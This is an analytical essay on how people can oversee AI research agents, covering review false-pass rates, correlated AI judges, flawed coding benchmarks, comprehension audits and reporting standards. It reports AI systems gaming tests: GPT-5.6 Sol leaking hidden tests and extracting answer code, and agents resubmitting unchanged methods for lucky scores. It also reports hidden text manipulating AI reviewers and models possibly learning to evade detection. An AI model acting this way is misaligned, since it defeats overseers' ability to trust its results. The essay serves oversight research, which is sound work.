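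In studies that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, AI agents that reviewed student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Models also rated their own outputs too favourably, and text hidden in a submission could manipulate their verdicts. These findings come from older models, so the measurements would need to be repeated on current ones.

### How much one pass counts

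Suppose that 20% of an agent's results are wrong, and that a reviewer misses 30% of the wrong results but passes all the sound ones. Out of 1,000 results, the reviewer passes 800 sound ones and 60 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 860 that pass, 7% are wrong. In general, if *w* is the share of results that are wrong and *f* is the false-pass rate, the share of passing results that are wrong is

*wf* / (1 − *w* + *wf*).

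One pass reduces the risk of a flaw from 20% to 7%, which is still above the 4.8% limit for accepting a result when a flaw would cause a loss of 100 units.

Human reviewers probably have a false-pass rate above 30%. In controlled trials cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, people found a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts. If a reviewer missed 70% of wrong results, 15% of the results that passed would be wrong.

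Adding reviewers can help a lot if they miss different errors. Two independent reviewers who each miss 30% of errors would both pass only 18 of the 200 wrong results, so 2.2% of the accepted results would be wrong. With nine such reviewers, about 1 in 200,000 accepted results would be wrong.

### Nine reviewers worth about two

AI reviewers are not independent of one another. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two independent votes. The figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

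The models were wrong roughly a third of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, all nine would almost never have been wrong about the same pair, but this happened with 51 pairs. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent judges with the formula

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula can never give more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

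If nine reviewers are equivalent to two independent ones, about 2.2% of the results they accept are wrong. This estimate is rough because the formula measures how much information the votes contain, not how often all nine reviewers miss the same error. The 51 unanimous failures allow a more direct estimate. If all nine reviewers missed the same 5.1% of wrong results, as the judges did with the sentence pairs, 1.3% of the accepted results would be wrong. Both error rates are thousands of times higher than the 1 in 200,000 expected from nine independent reviewers.

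Kohli's task was much simpler than reviewing research, and the models tested are now old. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three of them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

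Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend reviewing an agent's work with another developer's model. They expect this to reduce the correlation without removing it, but Hossain and colleagues found no reduction. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A panel of six leading and five small models reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

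An overseer who already has one or two good AI reviews will therefore usually learn more from a different kind of check, such as a replication, than from another AI review. She can also have experts examine a random sample of the results AI reviewers accepted. Gusev and Bernal Neira want research fields to publish the error rates from such samples and to repeat the sampling whenever the models change.

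### Passing by trying often

An agent can also get a wrong result past a test by making many attempts. Suppose a test passes 5% of wrong results. If the agent submits 20 independent wrong results, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If an agent makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of passing a wrong result, the chance that at least one wrong result passes is 64%. If the attempts are variations on one idea, they will tend to pass or fail together, so the chance is between 5% and 64%. An overseer who sees only the result that passed will think the chance was 5%.

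She could demand a stricter test, but it would have to pass only about 0.26% of wrong results to keep the overall chance at 5%. It is usually easier to put the one result the agent selected through a second, independent test. If that test also passes 5% of wrong results, the chance of a wrong result passing both is 0.64 × 0.05, or 3.2%. This works only if the agent gets one try at the second test, because an agent that can see its score and submit again will eventually pass by luck.

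### Coding tests that pass wrong work

Some of the best evidence on false passes in practice comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. An AI system reads the description of a fault and changes the code to fix it. The change, called a patch, passes if the code then succeeds on tests that the system hasn't seen.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced stronger tests and applied them to 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%). In one problem, the code had to convert a password to text before using it. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without doing the conversion.

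The 19.8% is the share of passing patches that were wrong. The leading system's results also allow an estimate of the false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong patches that the original tests accepted. The system's score fell from 78.8% with the original tests to 62.2% with the stronger ones, so 37.8% of its patches were wrong. The original tests had accepted patches making up 16.6 of those percentage points, a false-pass rate of about 44%. This estimate assumes that the stronger tests' results are all correct and that every patch the original tests rejected was wrong.

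The number of false passes also depends on what counts as wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimated, from a manual check of suspicious patches, that 11% of passing patches were incorrect. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches from 2024 and 2025 agents. METR notes that the agents, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after feedback. A maintainer may also reject a working patch because it would be hard to maintain. A pass therefore gives an overseer much weaker evidence that she can use the code than that the fault is fixed.

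### OpenAI's two audits

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One required a particular function name, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

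GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could recall some of the original solutions or details of the problem texts. A pass on a faulty problem can therefore be a sign that the model has seen the answer.

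OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tasks have tests that cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete work can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, whereas OpenAI's AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

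Three engineers reviewed each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified before the benchmark's release in 2024, and developers then used it widely for 18 months before this audit. An overseer therefore can't assume that a test is sound just because experts approved it or because it is widely used.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

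| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the largest is at least 24 times the smallest. Counting an exploit as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding attempts with exploits left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

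METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. To calculate the two lower estimates, METR had to find out how the model had passed each task, which an overseer who receives only a list of passes can't do. Any cheating that METR missed would make the 11.3-hour estimate too high.

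### The study of ten alignment failures

A better-designed experiment can prevent some of these problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten faults in AI models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

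For each fault, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and submitted the trained model to a separate program, which scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. A method scored zero unless it improved the model on every benchmark, and the program disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents also had to describe each method before they saw its results, and an AI monitor compared the description with the code.

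Chen and colleagues then used three measures that the agents had not optimised:

- a held-out benchmark for each fault, which the agents were never told about
- Petri, an automated tool that tries to provoke misbehaviour in open-ended conversations
- models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large as the originals

The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults. From the leading methods, the researchers chose the one with the best held-out score to test on Petri and on the larger models. This slightly inflates the chosen method's held-out score, but they selected nothing on Petri. There, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length. The improvement also carried over to the larger models. In a separate trial, agents that optimised only one benchmark did not find a method that generalised,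 so the variety of benchmarks mattered.

The comparison with people is weaker. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection biases the figure upwards, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

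They also started 30 new runs from a human idea. These did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its fault. Opus 4.8 confirmed the cheating, but the agents ran on the same model, so it may have missed tricks that it would also fail to recognise in its own work.

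Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they note that these measures are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they acknowledge that the methods may have damaged abilities they didn't measure. They also say that their participants may not represent the strongest human researchers.

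In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 and brought its Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This time, the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results.

### When a test can stand in for understanding

These cases suggest four conditions under which an overseer can rely on a test of a result she doesn't understand:

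- The test measures the property that her decision depends on.
- The agent could not optimise against the test, including by making repeated attempts.
- Somebody has measured the test's false-pass rate on errors similar to those the agent makes.
- The company can undo a mistake.

A company can measure a test's false-pass rate by running the test on results it knows are wrong. If it tries 60 wrong results and none passes, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 wrong results, again with none passing. The wrong results have to resemble the agent's own mistakes, because a test that catches every crude error may still miss subtle ones. Even a careful measurement can be too optimistic once the company replaces the agent, which is one reason for the last condition.

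The claim that the new training recipe saves 10% of computing power can meet all four conditions. A separate team trains several models with each recipe, at the size the company intends to use. It measures the computing power directly and scores the models on new questions. The agent cannot see the questions and submits only one recipe. Beforehand, the team runs the same test at a smaller scale on 60 recipes with known flaws, such as leaked questions or a lucky first run, and none of them passes the test. If the new recipe later performs worse than expected, the company goes back to the old one.

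If 10% of the agent's recipes are flawed and the test passes at most 5% of those, at most about 0.6% of the recipes that pass are flawed, well below the 4.8% limit. The overseer can therefore approve the recipe for the model sizes and abilities the team tested. She would need a slightly better test for a flagship model, where a flaw would mean a loss of 1,000 units and the limit is 0.5%.

The claim that a model is honest currently meets none of the conditions. The study of ten faults defines deception as a model saying, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. Researchers can test this where they have a good idea of what the model believes. An overseer of research agents also needs to know whether the model is honest about work that nobody else understands. A benchmark can't easily cover that, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that a benchmark score is only a proxy for it.

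A company that wants an honest model will also train it to do well on tests of honesty, and the model may recognise the tests. Nobody can properly measure how often dishonest models pass, because that would require a collection of models known to be dishonest in the ways that matter and good at hiding it. Researchers can train dishonest models on purpose, but these may be easier to catch than one that became dishonest by accident. If a dishonest model is allowed to do safety research on its successor, the company may not discover the mistake in time to undo it.

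The overseer can still accept a narrower claim from the same evidence, such as that a training method made a particular model lie less on a benchmark the agents had never seen. She can use that claim to decide which method to study next. To conclude that the model is honest, she would also have to know why its score improved. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to evade detection. METR adds that a traditional evaluation before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

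## Who must hold the knowledge and how they can show it

To rely on a test of a training recipe, an overseer has to know what the test measures, how often it passes flawed recipes, how many attempts the agent had, and whether the company can go back to the old recipe. In a large company, four different people may each know one of these things, and the overseer may not be one of them.

### One person or a team

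Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access for a single overseer. On their account, several people can share responsibility for a risk, but only if each meets the conditions. They leave groups out for simplicity and say the definition can be adapted to include them. AI research needs that adaptation, because no one knows everything about a large project. Bodkin and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect one named individual to answer for a whole piece of research. They ask instead that each key aspect have a responsible person who understands it.

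That standard is realistic, but a team can meet it and still miss a flaw. Suppose one engineer knows that the agent tried forty variants of the recipe, another knows that scores on this benchmark vary by about one percentage point from run to run, and the overseer knows that the new recipe gained two points. Anyone who knew all three facts would suspect luck, because the best of forty variants with no real benefit would appear to gain at least that much about 60% of the time. If the three don't share what they know, the company approves the recipe. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem. Testers knew that the system could misclassify aircraft, but nobody had taught the crews to expect it.

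A team can therefore hold the knowledge jointly, as long as whoever makes the decision receives the facts that could change it and knows enough to combine them. She doesn't need to know, for example, how her colleague measured the noise. Bodkin and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. They conclude that approval is meaningful only if the approver understands the system, but their grading requires only that somebody on the team can answer each question. An approver who knows nothing could therefore pass if a colleague knew all the answers. A company could prevent this by making the approver answer the questions her decision depends on.

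### How a comprehension audit works

In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a contribution explain it to independent auditors. A contribution is a unit of research that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe, a new dataset, or a completed experiment and its conclusions. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it agents did.

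The auditors are technical experts, preferably from outside the company, who spend months there with access to its code and records. They choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important or people seem to have paid it little attention. They study the experiment design, the code and the history of decisions without telling the team. They hold the meeting soon after notifying the team, so that people have little time to learn what they should already have known.

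The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must also say when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work. The depth that auditors expect varies with the subject:

| Required depth | Subjects | A question about the training recipe |
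|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and the research process | What does the code do with a run that crashes? |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | Which results were unexpected, and what did the team do about them? |
| Limited | Model internals and the root causes of model behaviour | What does the field already know about why such recipes work? |

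Model internals are in the lowest tier because nobody could meet a higher standard. A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from code that developers write, and researchers can't yet explain most of it by examining the resulting numbers. If companies had to stop work until someone could explain it, all frontier AI research would halt. The exemption is necessary, but it allows a team to pass an audit without knowing why its model gives honest answers in tests.

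Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the audit with an invented case, which they drafted with an AI model. A team has built software that tries many training configurations and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team's lead explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead says the software excludes it. A colleague opens the code and finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win, and nobody knows whether one ever has. The team fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every code change at normal speed.

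A team passes if at least one contributor can adequately answer each question. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if the gap is in a less important part. It fails if it has even one critical gap. The company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including release for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. The team can appeal, but the pause continues in the meantime. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and the company withdraws the affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, so they have less reason to bluff.

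### What seventeen passes show

Auditors can examine only a sample of contributions. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits this requires:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
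| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

All nine numbers are correct. If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of finding at least one failure, and 16 audits have a chance just under 99%.

A company might be tempted to read the table backwards and treat 17 passes in a row as proof that its people understand their work. But 17 passes are fairly likely even when many contributions would fail. To find the highest failure rate compatible with them at 95% confidence, we set the chance of 17 passes to 5%:

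(1 − *f*)¹⁷ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 16%.

After 17 passes, it is still possible that nobody properly understands one in six of the contributions. The company would need 59 passes in a row to show that this rate is below 5%.

These figures also assume that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognise it only half the time, 17 audits have a 90% chance of finding a failure when the true failure rate is 25%, and 17 passes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 32%.

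Like random checks of an agent's runs, random audits can easily miss a single important case. If a thousand contributions include one that nobody understands, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of including it. The company should always audit the work behind its largest decisions, such as whether to adopt a new research agent.

### Measurements of declining understanding

Bodkin and colleagues point out that no frontier AI company has published a measure of how well its people understand what agents produce. Existing measurements cover other people or related quantities.

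The strongest causal evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiments, in which developers learning a new programming library understood it less well when they used AI and were not significantly faster on average. However, the experiments did not test researchers explaining their own projects.

Bodkin and colleagues collected data on how people reviewed code in 2,135 open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code by the end. People still reviewed about 80% of code changes that showed no trace of AI use, the same share as before. But reviewers wrote far fewer comments per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of its 2024 level for changes with no trace of AI use and 36%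 for changes with such a trace.

Multiplying the growth in code by the fall in the comment rate gives between 1.0 and 1.3, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different groups of people. It suggests that reviewers are no lazier than before, but their attention hasn't grown with the amount of code.

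For the 42 busiest accounts, each of which merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%. Among projects that were active throughout, it fell to about 40%.

None of these figures measures understanding directly. A reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to say about it, and the line counts include automatically generated files that nobody would comment on. The data also come from public projects, and companies may review their private code differently.

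### What researchers say about it

Testimony from inside the companies is more direct but harder to generalise from. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have described barely looking at code, relying on one model to read another's output, and losing track of their own work. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a July 2026 post by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. He describes steps of AI adoption and writes that "Anthropic is on step 3 and pushing toward 4". At step 3, people manage by exception, stepping in only when something goes wrong. At step 4, AI agents start most of the other agents.

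According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI has also warned that people could become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". That is a forecast, whereas the staff describe what they already do. A few volunteers can't show how common their experience is, and Cherny is describing the use of a tool that his company sells. Still, the speakers have little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance, and their statements are consistent with the direction of change in the measurements. The combined evidence makes a decline in understanding likely but doesn't show how large it is.

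### Control without following every result

Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that people can keep up with research agents, but they argue that people can stay in control anyway. Chess programs now play better than any person, yet people still choose what to use them for.

They think people can keep control of the research without anyone having to follow every result. People would set the research goals and be able to stop the work. Machines and agents would check the results, and experts would measure how often those checks fail. Enough people would understand the field to examine a sample of results, notice an error that many results share, and judge what direction the research should take. Further restrictions would apply to producing, releasing or using a correct result that could do harm.

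This position requires less knowledge per result than a comprehension audit does, but each part still requires some. The power to stop is useful only if someone learns in time of a reason to use it. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. To measure how often a check fails, experts must recognise the errors in their sample. They can do this for code or mathematics, but much less reliably for an argument that a model is safe.

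The supply of experts may be the weakest part of oversight. Researchers used to acquire judgement by spending years on the smaller tasks that agents now do. Gusev and Bernal Neira know of no tested way to replace that experience. They want research fields to train more people, but admit they can't yet say what those people will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* says software developers can likewise become so distant from agent-written code that they struggle to fix even simple problems in it.

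The two papers mainly disagree about the default. Bodkin and colleagues want people to understand every contribution unless there is a strong case that the work is safe without that understanding. Gusev and Bernal Neira would let each field accept some kinds of result on agents' judgement alone, once measurements show that agents judge them as well as people do. The field would reverse that decision if later measurements were worse. Gusev and Bernal Neira also expect each field to name results that it won't build on until a person has understood them.

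Gusev and Bernal Neira's approach is enough for a training recipe with a good independent test. Requiring someone to understand every detail would add work without changing many decisions. But nobody can yet measure how often agents are wrong when they review a claim that the next research agent is safe, so even this approach doesn't justify leaving that judgement to agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira acknowledge that giving up control is most dangerous in AI development itself.

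### Costs and limits of the examination

No company has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits by two full-time auditors. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting onboarding and system access. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, which a large AI company can easily spare.

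The estimate leaves out the time people would spend learning about work they now approve without understanding, which is probably the largest cost. If agents produce contributions faster than people can learn about them, the company has to slow down. The audits are supposed to cause this slowdown, but it gives a company in a race a strong reason to weaken them. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access may go along with this, so Bodkin and colleagues prefer mandatory audits by people the company doesn't choose.

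A team might also rehearse, since a good AI tutor could teach them in a few days a recipe that nobody understood when the company approved it. The short notice and follow-up questions make this harder. Auditors also look for records from the time of the decision, such as an overseer's note, written before she opened the write-up, of what would make her reject the recipe.

If every team in the pilot does well, that could mean staff understand their work or that the audit can't detect when they don't. Bodkin and colleagues concede that the pilot couldn't distinguish between these explanations. The company could test this by including some volunteers who had read only an AI summary of a contribution. If auditors passed them too, the company would know that a pass is weak evidence of understanding.

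Even a perfect audit would test people rather than results. In a second invented case, an engineer sees a six-point swing on a benchmark, runs it again, and reports only the second result. The engineer admits to having no justification for leaving out the first and never found out what caused the swing. The team still passes because the engineer noticed the problem, can list plausible causes, and can explain the recorded decision not to investigate further. The auditors treat the faulty reasoning as an error of scientific judgement and only recommend improvements. This rule encourages people to be open about mistakes, but it also lets a company pass every audit and still act on wrong results, so the company needs independent tests as well.

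Expecting an audit may also change how overseers behave. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully. But Sterz and colleagues warn that if overseers have to justify overriding a system, some will accept outputs they doubt. A comprehension audit largely avoids this problem because overseers have to explain the work they accepted. The risk is that they will reject sound results because they can't explain them.

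### What existing rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, comes closest to making overseers' knowledge a legal requirement. In the 2024 text that Sterz and colleagues analyse, providers must enable overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. Overseers must also be able to interpret its output, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Article 26 adds that organisations using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

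These rules probably don't apply to an AI research agent used inside a laboratory. The Act's high-risk categories cover certain regulated products and uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, but not AI research. Article 2 also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and research and development on AI systems before they reach the market or enter service. A coding agent that a company also sells to the public wouldn't qualify for the research-only exemption, but using it to design training recipes isn't on the high-risk list.

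Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't require a comprehension audit. Companies must make it possible for overseers to understand the system, but the article doesn't specify how overseers should show that they do. Sterz and colleagues criticise it for being vague about this understanding when it is precise about a stop button. They also note that it never mentions the system's inputs, which overseers may need to understand just as well as its outputs.

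Voluntary certification doesn't show that a company's staff understand their work. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors for the standard check that a company has management processes.

Nuclear power has a stricter system. In the United States, nobody may operate a reactor's controls without a personal licence, which requires a written examination and a practical test. Each operator needs a licence because they may have to act within minutes, before anyone else can help. A research team usually has time to consult, so a standard that its members meet jointly suits it better. Licensing also works for reactors because their designs change slowly and engineers understand the physics. Companies replace research agents every few months, and nobody fully understands how the agents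 work, so a licence to oversee one could soon be out of date. Examining overseers on a particular piece of work avoids that problem, though companies would have to keep repeating the examination. Companies could still use a practical test, since an overseer who can explain a recipe may not notice when one is flawed.

### A proposal for reporting on handoff

Pistillo and colleagues propose practical tests of this kind as part of a new reporting standard. They use the word "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI research to agents, including its review and its most important decisions. They want CAISSI, a US government centre for AI standards, to set up a task force that quickly writes a first version. Companies would then report to the government, in published documents or both:

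- the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers
- the time between an agent's action and a person's fix
- how independently agents work on each type of task, with a warning for any line of research in which AI leads every task
- how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without approval
- which decisions the company reserves for people, and any that an agent made anyway
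- how often people override flawed proposals that the company has planted among the agents' recommendations for those decisions

The proposal responds to gaps in what companies disclose. Anthropic has said it may require human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which ones. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, redactions removed most of the decisive evidence. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run, and want independent assessors to check the reports.

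The reported times would show when reviewers can no longer keep up. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing about 50 a week, as they do at Anthropic, the review would take almost two years. They could presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how much faster.

Planted flaws have precedents in other fields. American airport security officers see fake images of weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the examiners already know. Companies have let outsiders test their AI monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They warn that reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the results would probably overstate how many real flaws people catch.

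Of these measures, the override rate is closest to the knowledge condition, because it shows whether people's knowledge changes their decisions. A company could plant a recipe whose training data contains the benchmark questions and see whether the overseer rejects it. But she could reach an override rate of 100% by rejecting everything, so the company would also have to report how many sound proposals she rejected.
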